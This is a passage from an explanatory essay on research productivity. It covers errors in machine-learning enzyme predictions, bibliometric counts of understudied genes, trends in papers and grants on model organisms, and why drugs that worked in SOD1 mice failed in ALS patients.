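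De Crécy-Lagard, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of current machine learning models in predicting enzymatic functions*, then compared 453 of the *E. coli* predictions with databases and published experiments, one by one:

| Result of the check | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Correct, but already in a standard protein database | 136 |
| Correct, but vaguer than the existing description | 27 |
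| Correct and missing from the database | 3 |
| Impossible to confirm or refute | 42 |
| Inconsistent with the evidence | 245 |

The model was right in 37 per cent of cases, but fewer than 1 per cent of its predictions were both right and not already in the database. For 121 proteins it gave exactly the EC number already in the database, and 87 per cent of those numbers were in the version of the database used to train it.

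A biologist would have avoided many of the errors. The model predicted that one protein makes mycothiol, a substance that *E. coli* doesn't produce. It labelled 12 proteins as histidine kinases, a common type of sensor, although none resembled that family. De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues think that when the model had too little information, it defaulted to functions that were common in its training data.

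The researchers also looked for signs that could warn users of an error. The model's correct predictions relied heavily on a few positions in the protein, often ones known to be important for the reaction, while no position stood out in its wrong predictions. A future model might use this difference to flag uncertain predictions.

The check covered only enzymes and one model, published in 2023. Vaccaro and colleagues report that newer models do better, some by also using information about neighbouring genes, much as Sorek's group did with retrons. But they say these models are still least reliable for genes unlike any that biologists have studied, which make up most of the unknown ones. For now, computers are more useful for suggesting experiments than for replacing them.

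A prediction can pass a laboratory test and still be wrong. One of the three predictions that had passed such a test was that the protein YciO does the same job as a related protein, TsaC, whose function biologists identified in 2009. YciO does carry out TsaC's reaction in a test tube, but about 20,000 times more slowly, and it can't do TsaC's job in living cells. Biologists suspect that YciO helps to process the RNA in ribosomes, but they still don't know what it does.

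## How often papers report on a gene for the first time

An inventory gives the number of genes that biologists don't yet understand, but not how quickly they are working through them or how much effort it takes. In 2023 a group of researchers, mainly in Singapore, studied both questions in two species. Tantoso and colleagues searched about 100,000 papers on yeast for the names of its genes, and Tantoso, Eisenhaber and colleagues (2023), in *About the dark corners in the gene function space of Escherichia coli*, did the same with about 170,000 papers on the bacterium. They compared the number of genes that appeared in the literature for the first time each year with the number of papers, a rough measure of effort.

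### How the count works

Most papers name several genes. If each paper counted once for every gene in it, a passing mention would count as much as a study of that gene alone, so the group divided each paper among its genes. A gene's score is the sum of n/N over all papers, where n is the number of times a paper names that gene and N is the number of times it names any gene. A score of 1 is one full publication equivalent (FPE), which equals one paper that names only that gene.

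Suppose three papers mention a gene:

| Year of paper | Times it names this gene | Times it names any gene | FPEs added | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2006 | 15 | 50 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| 2008 | 24 | 30 | 0.80 | 1.15 |

In the group's terms, this gene reached T0 (its first mention) in 2001 and T1 (a total of one FPE) in 2008. A gene reaches T5 at five FPEs and T10 at ten.

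In practice, genes reach the thresholds after more papers than T5 and T10 suggest. The median *E. coli* gene had 13 papers when it reached T5 and 26 when it reached T10, and the group places the step between the two thresholds at about 20 papers. Genes that entered the literature in 1995 or later took about 15 years to reach T10.

Software searched the titles and abstracts of papers, and the full text only of those that were free to reuse. It could miss a gene whose name was not in its dictionary, or mistake the name of a strain for the name of a gene. It found no paper for 176 *E. coli* genes, but the researchers searched by hand and found at least one for 31 of them. They warn against using the data to date the first paper on any particular gene, though they trust it for trends.

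### Fewer new genes in more papers

In the late 1990s, papers reported on about 300 yeast genes for the first time each year. Recently the number has been about 30, roughly what it was in 1980. The total number of papers on yeast genes kept rising throughout, apart from a dip in 2022 that the group attributes to the pandemic.

In *E. coli*, the number of genes mentioned for the first time each year rose until 2009 and then fell to about 10. Meanwhile, according to the group's fitted trend, researchers published about 10,900 more papers on *E. coli* genes in 2021 than in 2007, or more than a thousand for each new gene.

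Most of these papers are about a few famous genes. In yeast, 235 genes with at least 75 FPEs each account for about 45 per cent of the literature, while some 4,100 genes with fewer than ten account for 12 per cent. *E. coli* research is even more concentrated: 342 genes with at least 100 FPEs each account for 65 per cent of the literature, while the 2,366 genes with fewer than ten, over 55 per cent of all its genes, account for less than 4 per cent.

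Tantoso and colleagues find it tragic that first mentions of yeast genes began to fall just as the complete genome appeared, and conclude that sequencing did not boost the discovery of gene functions. The timing supports this conclusion less than it seems to. The *E. coli* genome came out in 1997, and first mentions of genes in that species kept rising for another twelve years. First mentions of yeast genes also peaked while laboratories were sequencing the genome piece by piece, and a paper describing one piece may have introduced many genes at once. If so, part of the later decline reflects the end of that project.

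### Where the fifty years come from

The estimate that yeast biologists need about fifty more years to complete their list comes from a simple division:

| Threshold | Yeast genes still below it | Genes that reach it each year | Years needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First mention (T0) | 640 | about 30 | 21 |
| Five FPEs (T5) | 3,801 | about 70 | 54 |
| Ten FPEs (T10) | 4,760 | about 100 | 48 |

The last two rows can't both be right, because every gene has to pass five FPEs before it reaches ten. They conflict because the method assumes that the yearly numbers will stay constant, although the number reaching T5 has been falling and the number reaching T10 has been rising. If the number reaching T10 each year keeps rising by nearly three a year, as it has recently, all the genes will get there in about 33 years. If biologists instead bring the same share of the remaining genes to T10 each year,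 as in the fixed-pool model, about 1,700 will still be below it after 48 years.

Ten FPEs is also a strange definition of a finished gene. The number of yeast genes with no known function is only about a fifth of the number below T10, so biologists must already know something about what most of those 4,760 genes do. The forecast estimates when every yeast gene will reach ten FPEs, though some genes may never need that many papers.

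For *E. coli*, the same division gives about 30 years, since about 80 genes reach T10 each year. The group itself estimates 25 to 30 years.

### Did biologists run out of new genes?

By 2019 biologists had mentioned about 95 per cent of *E. coli* genes in papers. With so few genes left, first mentions had to become rare whatever biologists chose to study.

A rough calculation suggests that the fixed-pool model predicts most of the fall in first mentions of yeast genes, even if nobody avoided new ones. If first mentions dropped in a straight line from 300 in 1997 to 30 in 2021, about 4,100 genes entered the literature in those years. Another 640 are still unmentioned, so there were about 4,700 at the start. The pool of unmentioned genes has therefore shrunk about sevenfold, while first mentions fell about tenfold.

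But biologists' effort also grew. In the model, more work should raise the share of the remaining genes that they reach each year, but by the same calculation this share fell from about 6 per cent to about 5 per cent. Each paper has become less likely to be the first to mention any given remaining gene. Either these genes are harder to study or fewer people are trying to study them.

The later thresholds make a better test, because far more genes are still below them. About 2,100 yeast genes have less than one FPE and 3,800 have less than five. Even so, the number reaching T1 each year has fallen since about 2000, and the number reaching T5 since about 2013. Tantoso's group takes this as a sign that biologists have turned away from poorly understood genes.

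In yeast there is a more mundane explanation. Papers on a gene take time to accumulate, so a peak in first mentions should lead to later peaks at the higher thresholds. First mentions peaked in 1997, and yeast genes have taken about 16 years on average to get from first mention to T5. That would put the T5 peak in about 2013, which is when the number reaching T5 began to fall. T1 fits less well, because genes have taken nearly seven years on average to reach it, which would put its peak around 2004. If this explanation is right, the number reaching T10 should have peaked in about 2017. The fitted trend was still rising in 2021, but it fits the yearly numbers so loosely that it could have missed a recent decline.

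The delay doesn't explain the timing in *E. coli*. The number of genes reaching T1 began to fall in 2009, the same year as the number of first mentions, although genes had taken nearly six years on average to go from first mention to T1. The number reaching T5 began to fall in 2013, whereas the delay would have put the peak in the mid-2020s. Something else must have changed while about 690 genes that had been mentioned still had less than one FPE.

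The falls at T5 may not be real in either species. They cover only nine years, and a trend that steep could arise by chance about 7 per cent of the time in yeast and 9 per cent in *E. coli*. The falls at T1 are much harder to explain by chance. So the best evidence here that biologists slowed down before they ran out of genes is the fall at T1 in *E. coli*, which is a fairly small change in one species.

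### Too difficult or too risky?

Tantoso's group blames how universities and funders organize research. The group assumes that a paper costs $250,000, so the 20 papers that bring an *E. coli* gene close to T10 cost about $5 million. A young researcher typically has a grant of a few hundred thousand dollars and a contract of at most five years. On this view, the genes are accessible, but studying them puts a researcher's career at risk.

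The group's figures are also consistent with difficulty playing a part. In yeast, the average wait from first mention to T1 has stayed between six and seven years, whether a gene entered the literature in the 1960s or after 2000. Tantoso and colleagues conclude that better technology doesn't help much at this stage, and that each gene needs a clever idea. They think technology did help at later stages, because genes first mentioned since 2000 reached T10 after about 14 years instead of 20. But that average includes only genes that have already reached T10, and none of them has had more than about 22 years to do so. It excludes the slower genes, so much of the apparent speed-up may not be real.

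Research on human genes offers more ways to separate the two explanations. The same group had counted human genes first, and *Darkness in the Human Gene and Protein Function Space* (2018) found that fewer than 5,000 of them had at least 100 FPEs each. Papers reported on about 550 human genes for the first time in 2000, the peak year, and the yearly number then fell sharply. Yet about 4,000 genes, nearly a fifth of the total, still had no paper in 2017, so it is harder to argue that biologists were simply running out of new genes to study.

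Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018), in *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, tested whether a gene's physical and biological properties could predict how many papers had been written about it. They used 430 properties, such as the gene's length and the amount of its product in tissues. The predicted and actual rankings of genes by number of papers had a correlation of 0.64, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. Just 15 of the properties predicted the rankings almost as well. Many of these affect how easily older methods could detect a gene, which supports the idea that biologists studied the easiest genes first.

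Adding the number of papers on related genes in other species raised the correlation to 0.87. If nobody has studied a gene in flies or yeast, people tend not to study the human version either, so neglecting a gene in a model organism can delay work on human genes.

Stoeger and his colleagues think difficulty is no longer the main obstacle. They calculated that 27 per cent of human genes had never received the equivalent of a full paper, but public databases already held results that could help plan an experiment on 83 per cent of those. The 16 per cent of genes that biologists had reported by 1991 still accounted for 49 per cent of the literature in 2015. They estimated, by extending the trend in single-gene studies, that it will take at least five decades to study every human gene properly. This estimate is close to the yeast forecast and is no more reliable.

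The pandemic provided a natural test of whether researchers choose genes out of habit, since nobody could have spent years studying which genes matter in COVID-19. *COVID-19 research risks ignoring important host genes due to pre-established research patterns* compared the early literature with large experiments that had searched the whole genome for relevant human genes. Researchers ignored the genes these experiments identified unless those genes were already well studied for other reasons. The comparison covers only the first months of the pandemic, and it can't establish how important the ignored genes are.

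In *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline* (2024), Richardson, Tejedor Navarro and colleagues looked for the stage at which researchers drop unfamiliar genes. In 148 studies of gene activity, the activity of 18,295 human genes changed in at least one experiment, but the titles and abstracts named only 161 of them, mostly famous ones. Researchers who later cited these studies made much the same choices. Researchers therefore drop unfamiliar genes between finishing the experiment and publishing the paper.

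A title has room for only a few gene names, so the small number is unsurprising. And 18,295 is nearly all human protein-coding genes, so a change in one experiment is weak evidence that a gene matters. The preference for well-known genes is more informative. Choosing them doesn't seem to be a sensible way to win recognition, because papers on less-studied human genes have tended to collect more citations since 2001. But those citations reflect only the projects that succeeded, and a researcher deciding whether to start one also has to consider those that never produced a paper.

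The most recent study puts more weight on biology. In *Evolutionary and functional constraints structure human gene research visibility*, Eswaran, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) found that little-studied human genes tend to be younger in evolutionary terms, less active, and active in fewer tissues. A young gene may have no counterpart in a fly or a mouse, and a gene that works in only one tissue may be inactive in the cells that laboratories usually grow. In a model of about 17,000 genes, a gene's average activity had the strongest link with the number of papers about it.

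Difficulty and habit are hard to separate because one can lead to the other. Biologists found the most active genes first because old methods detected them most easily, then built tools that made those genes even easier to study. But the studies of human genes are good evidence that researchers pass over some genes they could study now. It is less clear how far this applies to yeast and *E. coli*. Researchers have had collections of deletion strains for both organisms for about two decades, so a shortage of basic tools is less likely to be the reason some of their genes remain unstudied.

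### What a first mention is worth

A gene counts as mentioned if a paper names it, even just in a list of genes that some treatment affected. The method leaves out genes that appear only in the data tables of large experiments. If a screen of the yeast deletion collection gave the first real clue to what a gene does, but the result appeared only in a table, the gene still counts as unmentioned. The count may therefore understate what biologists learned after 2000, when they began to rely on such screens.

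Paper counts are also an imperfect measure of effort. The software could read more full texts as open access spread, so it probably found gene names in recent papers that it would have missed in similar older ones. Some papers contain no research. *Protection of the human gene research literature from contract cheating organizations* deals with "paper mills", businesses that write papers for customers. Both problems would exaggerate the growth in effort, and so the fall in new genes per paper.

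The rise at T10 and above also calls for caution, because every paper adds exactly one FPE in total, split among its genes, so genes must accumulate more FPEs as the number of papers grows. Tantoso's group interprets the rise as a boom in safe work on familiar genes, but many of those FPEs come from papers that mention a gene without studying it. The most-mentioned gene in *E. coli* makes the enzyme β-galactosidase, which biologists routinely use as a laboratory tool, for example to show whether another gene is switched on.

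Newly reported genes may also matter less than those reported earlier. The inventories showed that *E. coli* cells can usually survive without their uncharacterized genes. Stoeger and Amaral (2022), in *The characteristics of early-stage research into human genes*, found something similar in humans. By 2018, 14 per cent of human genes had not appeared in the title or abstract of any paper. Among the genes in which natural selection tolerates damage least, a sign that people can hardly do without them, the figure was only 2.2 per cent. Stoeger and Amaral expect work on new genes to keep shrinking for this reason.

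They also found that the shrinking pool does not fully explain the shift. Since the late 1990s, genes first reported within the previous five years have received fewer papers than expected for their number, even after accounting for their apparent importance. Yet papers that introduced a gene were about twice as likely as papers on older genes to become highly cited. This suggests that the remaining genes are not all trivial, although an unfamiliar gene that appears in a title is probably one of the more interesting ones.

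Further work on a known gene can matter far more than a first mention. Biologists had already mentioned *eyeless* and *period* before the experiments that used *eyeless* to grow extra eyes and the prize-winning work on *period*. In a count like Tantoso's, this later work would add a few FPEs to each gene, just as papers that repeated an old result would.

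## How papers, grants and prizes are spread across organisms

Journals, grant databases and lists of prizewinners show which species biologists choose to study. If a species had few discoveries left to yield, researchers and funders would probably leave it. But they also leave for other reasons, as Nomura did when he moved from *E. coli* to yeast, and a species' share of a growing field can shrink even if the number of papers on it doesn't.

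### Papers by species

In 1990 the NIH gave some species special status as model organisms. Dietrich, Ankeny and Chen (2014), in *Publication trends in model organism research*, tracked the number of papers on these species over 40 years and found that the status did not guarantee growth. According to *Model organism databases*, an appeal for funding, papers on baker's yeast, fission yeast, the bread mould *Neurospora* and the social amoeba *Dictyostelium* appeared at a fairly constant rate. The successful species tended to have standardized strains and well-organized communities of researchers who exchanged materials and news.

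Dietrich and his co-authors also looked at the journal *GENETICS* since 1960 and found that papers on species other than the model organisms fell sharply. *A Pragmatist-Artifactualist view of experimental model organisms* puts the model organisms' share at about half in the 1960s and 1970s and three quarters from 1990. Yet the diversity of species in the journal did not decline. *The diversity of experimental organisms in biomedical research* (2017) reports that the variety of organisms in biomedical research as a whole has grown since 1975, though it may be much lower in NIH-funded research.

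In *A Bibliometric History of the Journal GENETICS*, Telis, Lehmann and colleagues (2016) searched the titles and available abstracts of all 18,698 papers published since the journal's first issue in 1916 and calculated the share that mentioned each organism. Raw counts would have been misleading because almost half of the papers came from the last twenty years of that period.

| Organism | Share of papers in *GENETICS*, 1916–2016 |
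|---|---|
| Fruit fly | Stable |
| Mouse | Stable |
| Baker's yeast | Rose steeply, then slipped from 20 to 17 per cent in the last decade |
| *E. coli* | Rose in mid-century, fell later |
| *Neurospora* | Prominent in the 1950s, then fell substantially |
| Maize | Nearly all the plant papers at first, then a steady fall |

The decline of *E. coli* is hard to interpret because researchers use the bacterium so routinely as a tool that they may not mention it in the abstract, and some who study it may now publish elsewhere.

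The fly's share of one journal stayed stable, but the total number of fly papers changed greatly. Cheng and colleagues counted 140,962 fly papers published between 1984 and 2024. Output grew by about 13 per cent a year until the late 1990s, doubling roughly every six years, and then levelled off. Some subjects, including neuroscience, ageing, immunology and toxicology, kept growing after that, so others must have shrunk. This fits the fly's earlier history, in which biologists kept using the same animal to study new questions.

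*The rise to dominance of genetic model organisms* (Farris, 2020) covers a single field, research on nervous systems and behaviour. In 1997 American laboratories published 53 papers in this field on the fruit fly and 28 on all other insects. In 2017 they published 106 on the fly and 16 on the others. Zebrafish papers rose while papers on other fish fell. Use of rats, chickens and the African clawed frog *Xenopus* also declined, although all three were on the NIH's list. The species that gained (the mouse, the zebrafish, the fly and *C. elegans*) were the four whose genes researchers could most easily alter.

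Grants show a similar shift, although the rising share did not come from more awards. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research in the United States, gave 17 per cent of its awards in this field to work on the four genetic organisms in 1997 and almost 28 per cent in 2017, while the total fell from 200 to 70. That is about 34 awards in 1997 and 20 in 2017, though Farris found no statistically reliable trend in the number. The four species gained share because the NSF cut awards for work on other organisms even more.

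The shift in papers began before the shift in grants. Farris concludes that researchers, perhaps together with reviewers and editors, started the change and that funders then reinforced it. Outside the United States, papers on other insects and other fish showed no significant decline. It seems unlikely that animals such as crickets and bees had little left to teach only American researchers, so the attraction of better tools and the competition for American grants are more plausible explanations.

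### Who gets the grants

The R01 is the NIH's main grant for projects that researchers propose themselves. Yang and Du (2025), in *Reaffirming the value of model organisms in training scientific minds*, searched the titles and abstracts of these grants for the names of three organisms. Yeast's projected share of R01 funding in 2025 was 69 per cent below its highest share since 2000. The fly's was 51 per cent below its own peak, and that of *C. elegans* was 44 per cent below.

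These are large falls, but the method has several weaknesses. Comparing with the best year exaggerates any decline, because that year may have been the best partly by luck. An organism's share of funding can halve while the amount stays the same, if total funding doubles. A search for "yeast" also finds projects that use yeast only to test human proteins. And if applicants have learned to write about human disease and leave the fly out of the abstract, the search will show a decline even though their experiments haven't changed.

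Farris measured such errors in counts of papers by checking the first 100 results of a topic search for the mouse in each of the years 2005, 2011 and 2017. Each year, between 13 and 17 of the results didn't belong in the count, and a search of titles alone would have missed between 36 and 39 that did. She trusted the trends because the errors were about the same size in all three years. Yang and Du don't report a similar check for grants.

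An earlier dispute shows that the method matters. In 2015 the fly researchers Michael Wangler, Shinya Yamamoto and Hugo Bellen argued that support for fly research was shrinking. *Fruit fly research paves the way for biomedical discoveries*, a Texas Children's Hospital press release about their article, reports that the number of R01 grants had fallen by 17 per cent across all fields in six years, and that fly research had lost more than other fields.

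Francis Collins, then director of the NIH, replied at a genetics conference in 2016 with an analysis by his staff. According to the conference's *Meeting Report* (2016), the analysis used verified grant records and found no reduction in funding for the fly. In a similar analysis by NIGMS, the NIH institute that funds much basic biology, at least two people read each application to confirm which organism the applicants planned to use.

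Collins also pointed out that applicants who proposed to work on flies, worms, zebrafish or *Xenopus* were more likely to win an R01 than the average applicant. *Policy Points* (2016), on the Genetics Society of America's blog Genes to Genomes, objected that this may not be a fair comparison. Much of the work on these animals goes through NIGMS, which funded 29.6 per cent of applications in 2015, compared with 18 per cent for the NIH as a whole and 13 per cent for its cancer institute. Fly researchers may therefore have done well because they applied to an institute that funds a larger share of its applications.

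BioEd Online's *US grants for zebrafish studies on the rise* gives some organisms' shares of R01 awards from 2008 to 2015. *C. elegans* rose slightly, from 0.87 to 0.98 per cent, and zebrafish rose from 0.8 to 1.27 per cent, while *Xenopus* fell from 0.83 to 0.57 per cent. The mouse had nearly half of the awards, and its share grew every year. The rise for *C. elegans* is consistent with Yang and Du, who measured from the peak and ended ten years later, but it rules out a steady fall over the whole period unless the two methods give different results.

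In 2016 the NIH institute that paid for most of the shared databases told their leaders to find other funders by 2020 and merge the databases into one. More than 11,000 people had signed an open letter of protest by the time Collins spoke. In the fixed-pool model, losing a good database would lower the fraction of remaining findings that a laboratory can make each year, so fly research would become less productive even if just as many findings remained.

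### Prizes and prestigious posts

Yang and Du also argue that research on model organisms wins far more recognition than its size would suggest. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private funder, supports selected scientists it calls investigators. At least 36 of its 273 investigators, or 13 per cent, work on yeast, *C. elegans* or the fly. To estimate the size of these fields, Yang and Du searched for American papers since 2000 with "gene" or "cell" in the title or abstract. They found about 1,150,000, of which 49,000, or 4.25 per cent, also named one of the three organisms. On these figures, the share of investigators who work on these organisms is about three times the share of papers that name them.

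The comparison is rough because it sets a share of people against a share of papers, and many of the papers report medical research by people who would never apply to be Hughes investigators. The keyword search also misses papers that don't name their organism in the abstract, which makes the field look smaller and its success more impressive. A fairer comparison would test whether fly researchers who applied to the institute were more likely to be chosen than other applicants with similar experience.

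Nobel Prizes are an even weaker guide to current research. Yang and Du count ten prizes shared by 18 scientists who worked on *C. elegans* and the fly, and five since 2000 to which yeast research contributed. But the committee often waits decades, as it did before rewarding Lewis and the research on *period*. If fly research had stopped producing important discoveries in 2005, the list of prizes might not show it until the 2030s. The number of prizes also can't grow with the number of scientists, so it doesn't measure yield per laboratory.

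Yang and Du, who work on *C. elegans* themselves, argue mainly that these organisms are good for training. They say a single student can carry out a whole project on a worm, from question to explanation, whereas projects on more complex animals often need several teams. That may be true, but it would be a reason to keep using the worm even if there were few discoveries left to make with it.

### The species that faded

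All of these comparisons start from organisms that are famous because research on them kept producing discoveries. Choosing them this way can greatly bias the results. Suppose that geneticists were seriously studying 64 species by 1910, and that each had an even chance of losing its prominence in any 25-year period. After a century, about four would still be prominent (64 × ½⁴). A historian who studied only those four would conclude that model organisms last at least a hundred years, although about half of the original species had faded within 25.

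These numbers are invented, and real species don't survive as model organisms by chance alone. Dietrich and colleagues found that successful species shared certain features. But researchers build good strains and organized communities partly because a species is already successful, so these features may be results of success as much as causes of it.

A fair sample would include species chosen before anyone knew how they would turn out. Someone could list every organism studied in *GENETICS* in the 1950s and follow each one to the present, recording how many laboratories worked on it, what they found and why researchers stopped using it. The list would include Beadle and Tatum's *Neurospora*, maize, the bacterium *Salmonella* and the single-celled *Tetrahymena*, all of which later lost much of their share of the journal's papers. It would still leave out species that researchers had already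 given up by the 1950s.

*Neurospora* is hard to classify. Its share of the papers in *GENETICS* fell, but the number of papers on it stayed roughly constant over the decades that Dietrich and his co-authors studied. It is also one of the species in the NIH's *Model Organisms for Biomedical Research*. The mould lost its central place in genetics but kept yielding results for the people who continued to work on it. Calling it a failure would be too harsh, though a list of great discoveries would hardly mention it after the 1950s.

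Maize faded differently, because geneticists still studied plants but many of them used other species. Plants as a group have about the same share of the journal as they had a century ago, but *Arabidopsis*, a small weed, now accounts for almost half of the plant mentions.

*Developmental biologists' choice of subjects approximates to a power law* tracked the ten most popular organisms in developmental biology from 1965 to 2005. The number of papers on the mouse increased throughout, while the numbers for the chicken and the rat rose and then declined. An organism's earlier popularity was a poor guide to how quickly it would gain or lose attention later.

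### Growing effort or lasting value?

Growing investment probably explains much of the rise in output before 2000. Growing at 13 per cent a year, the number of fly papers would have risen more than fivefold between 1984 and 1998. Much of that increase must have come from new people, including the crowd that made Hogness want to move on again in 1992.

Growth in the number of papers is a weaker explanation for the discoveries of the past 25 years, because the number of fly papers has been roughly level for about that long. During that time, biologists mapped the fly's brain and found that many neglected genes were essential. If growth alone had sustained the record of discoveries, important findings should have become noticeably rarer by now.

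The work that goes into papers can increase even when the number of papers stays level. Papers in *GENETICS* averaged one author in the journal's first decade and slightly more than four between 2006 and 2016. Part of the increase may come from a change in whom scientists credit, but a modern paper probably also takes more work.

Fission yeast researchers have published about 500 papers a year for some time. The curators of their database, PomBase, break each paper down into separate statements about what a gene does, and the number of statements per paper has risen. From the mid-1970s to the mid-1990s, a typical paper described the isolation of a single gene and gave a little information about its function. If a paper now takes four times as much work, it must contain four times as much of value for the yield per person to stay level. Counting statements can't show whether it does, because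 a large screen may add hundreds of minor ones.

Falling grant shares are also poor evidence that model organisms are running out of discoveries. Yang and Du attribute the falls to a growing preference for research with obvious relevance to human health, reflected in recent NIH policies that favour methods based on human cells and data. Gene editing has also made other species, such as ants, easier to study. BioEd Online reports that changes in grant shares between 2008 and 2015 broadly followed the number of applications, so reviewers were not simply turning against particular animals. Researchers may have applied less often because they saw fewer good questions, or because they expected to be rejected.

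The mouse's share of grants was still growing in 2015, which is hard to explain if species run out of discoveries as biologists study them. Geneticists have bred mice for slightly longer than flies, and mouse research receives far more money, so the mouse should be among the first species to run out. Mice are more complex than flies, which might leave more to discover, but this doesn't explain why the rat lost neuroscience papers while the mouse gained them. The mouse had better genetic tools than the rat and is more closely related to humans than the fly, and those two advantages explain the pattern better than how long biologists had studied each animal.

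## Tests of mouse results against human ones

The mouse's closeness to humans is useful only if results in mice also hold in people. If they don't, mouse research could produce papers for decades without helping patients.

Mice that carry a mutated human *SOD1* gene show how this might happen. *SOD1* mutations cause some inherited cases of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), the most common motor neuron disease, in which the nerve cells that control the muscles die. *Optimised and Rapid Pre-clinical Screening in the SOD1G93A Transgenic Mouse Model* reports that researchers have used these mice since 1994. The mice lose the same nerve cells as patients and gradually become paralysed. Scientists can examine their nervous tissue at every stage of the disease, whereas most human tissue comes from people who have already died. Scientists have learned a great deal about how the nerve cells fail,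 but drugs that helped the mice kept failing in patients.

### From animal experiment to approved treatment

A new treatment usually has to pass through several stages:

1. Researchers give animals something that resembles a human disease, treat some of them and compare them with the rest.
2. Toxicologists look for harmful doses, usually in more than one species.
3. Doctors try the treatment in small groups of people, first to check that it is safe and then to see whether it seems to work.
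4. They run a larger randomized controlled trial (RCT), in which chance decides who gets the new treatment.
5. A regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), decides whether to approve it.

Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of animal-to-human translation*, combined 122 reviews covering 367 treatments for 54 diseases to estimate how many treatments tested in animals go on to human studies and approval. Of the 281 treatments first tested in animals at least ten years earlier, 50 per cent had reached some kind of human study, 40 per cent a randomised controlled trial and 5 per cent approval.

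Ineichen and colleagues found that 5 per cent of treatments tested in animals, whatever the result, won approval. *The 5% Problem*, a review that argues for non-animal methods, wrongly describes this as the approval rate for treatments that succeed in animals. The figure doesn't mean that animals mislead researchers 95 per cent of the time, because half of the treatments never reached a human study, and nobody knows whether their animal results would have held. Others failed to win approval for reasons unrelated to animals. A trial may be too small to detect a real benefit, and companies have little reason to pay for large trials of melatonin or curcumin, which anyone can sell. For 49 treatments, the first animal study came out after the first clinical one.

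Treatments for circulatory diseases, including stroke, also lower the average approval rate. They made up 166 of the 281 treatments, and regulators had approved only about 1 per cent of them. Without them, the rate would be roughly 10 per cent. The rate for cancer was 20 per cent, though this is based on only 15 treatments.

The success rate of animal research can depend heavily on which treatments are counted. *Animal to human translation*, an earlier review, describes a study of 101 papers that had announced promising new treatments on the basis of animal data. Doctors tested 16 of these treatments in clinical trials, and 12 had positive results. The success rate was therefore 12 per cent of the treatments announced, or 75 per cent of those tested. The second figure probably overstates how well animal results predict human ones, since doctors are likely to have tested the most promising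 treatments first.

Ineichen and colleagues also report 86 per cent "concordance" between animal and human results. For each of 62 treatments, they took the ratio of the share of clinical studies with positive results to the share of animal studies with positive results, and the average ratio was 0.86. This is different from the share of treatments that worked in animals and also worked in people. If half of the animal studies of a drug are positive, and so are half of the human ones, the ratio is 1, even though the animal studies disagree with each other. If researchers publish mainly their positive results in both animals and people, the ratio will also be close to 1 for a drug that does nothing.

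Across these 62 treatments, 79 per cent of animal studies were positive, compared with 62 per cent of clinical studies and 50 per cent of randomized controlled trials, which are stricter. Ineichen and colleagues suspect that many animal studies and early clinical trials share weaknesses, such as a lack of proper randomization.

*From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* followed 83 drugs that researchers had tested on injuries in small rodents and then in people. It counted three as clear successes and four as successes with caveats. Regulators had approved another 29, but for a different use, and the review listed only 15 as failures.

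Approval rates therefore don't measure how often mouse results are misleading about humans. To measure that, researchers have to examine why particular predictions failed. The experiment may have been poor, the mice may have had a different disease from the patients, or mice and people may really differ.

### Motor neuron disease: how chance can look like a cure

By 2008 at least 50 papers had described treatments that lengthened the lives of *SOD1* mice, but only one of those treatments, riluzole, had helped patients. That year Sean Scott and his colleagues at the ALS Therapy Development Institute, a non-profit laboratory in Massachusetts, reported how they had tried to find out why. Over five years the institute had tested more than 70 drugs in about 18,000 mice. The group retested eight drugs from well-known earlier studies, including minocycline, creatine and riluzole, at the published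 doses. None lengthened the animals' lives.

Scott's group used records from 5,429 mice to identify what, besides the drug, could make a treated group live longer. Females survive a little longer than males, so a group with more females tends to live longer. Littermates tend to resemble each other, so a drug can appear effective if most of a long-lived litter ends up in the treated group. The mice carry about 23 copies of the mutated gene, but some lose copies and then live longer. Some mice also die of causes unrelated to ALS.

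The group therefore recommended at least 24 mice in each group, half male and half female. It also advised researchers to divide each litter between the treated and untreated groups, check how many copies of the gene each mouse has, and leave out animals that die of other causes.

A simple calculation shows why the number of mice matters. Suppose untreated mice live for 130 days on average, with a standard deviation of 10 days, and a drug does nothing at all. The treated group will still sometimes live at least 5 per cent longer than the untreated group by luck:

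| Mice in each group | Chance of a false benefit of 5 per cent or more |
|---|---|
| 4 | 18% |
| 10 | 7% |
| 24 | 1% |

If 100 laboratories each tested a useless drug on two groups of ten mice, about seven would see an apparent benefit, and those seven would be the most likely to publish. Dividing litters unevenly between the groups would make false benefits more common. The number of mice needed depends on the strain and the size of the effect researchers hope to find. *S[+] Apomorphine is a CNS penetrating activator of the Nrf2-ARE pathway* used an inbred strain in which sex and litter made no difference to survival, and calculated that 13 to 15 mice per group were enough to detect a 10 per cent change.

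In 2014 Steve Perrin, who then led the institute's research, wrote in *Nature* that it had tested more than 100 drugs. Many had slowed the disease in the same kind of mouse in other laboratories, but none had worked in the institute's tests. Eight of them had failed in clinical trials that together involved thousands of patients. In the minocycline trial, patients who took the drug got worse faster than those who took a placebo.

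When researchers tested those eight drugs properly, they found no benefit in mice, just as doctors found none in patients, so the mice were not the problem. Testing a few hundred more mice first might have spared many patients a useless trial. Riluzole is the exception, because it extends patients' lives by a few months but did nothing for Scott's mice.

Poor experiments are common outside ALS too. Ineichen and colleagues describe a review of 37 stroke treatments whose benefits were smaller in early trials than in animal studies, and smaller still in large trials. The reviewers attributed this partly to animal studies in which treatments weren't assigned at random or researchers knew which animals had received them.

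### When the mice have the wrong disease

Better experiments may not solve the whole problem. *Lack of Effect of Methylene Blue in the SOD1 G93A Mouse Model* argues that chance and selective publication are unlikely to explain every apparent benefit of a drug in *SOD1* mice. It suggests that the mice may be a good model of ALS caused by *SOD1* mutations but a poor one of other forms. Those mutations cause only about 2 per cent of cases. In most patients a different protein, TDP-43, builds up in the nerve cells.

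The drug tofersen offers some support for this idea. It reduces the amount of SOD1 protein that cells make, and similar compounds lengthened the lives of mice and rats with a mutated *SOD1* gene. In 2023 the FDA gave tofersen accelerated approval for patients with *SOD1* mutations. The evidence is incomplete because the drug lowered a marker of nerve damage but didn't clearly slow patients' decline during the main 28-week trial.

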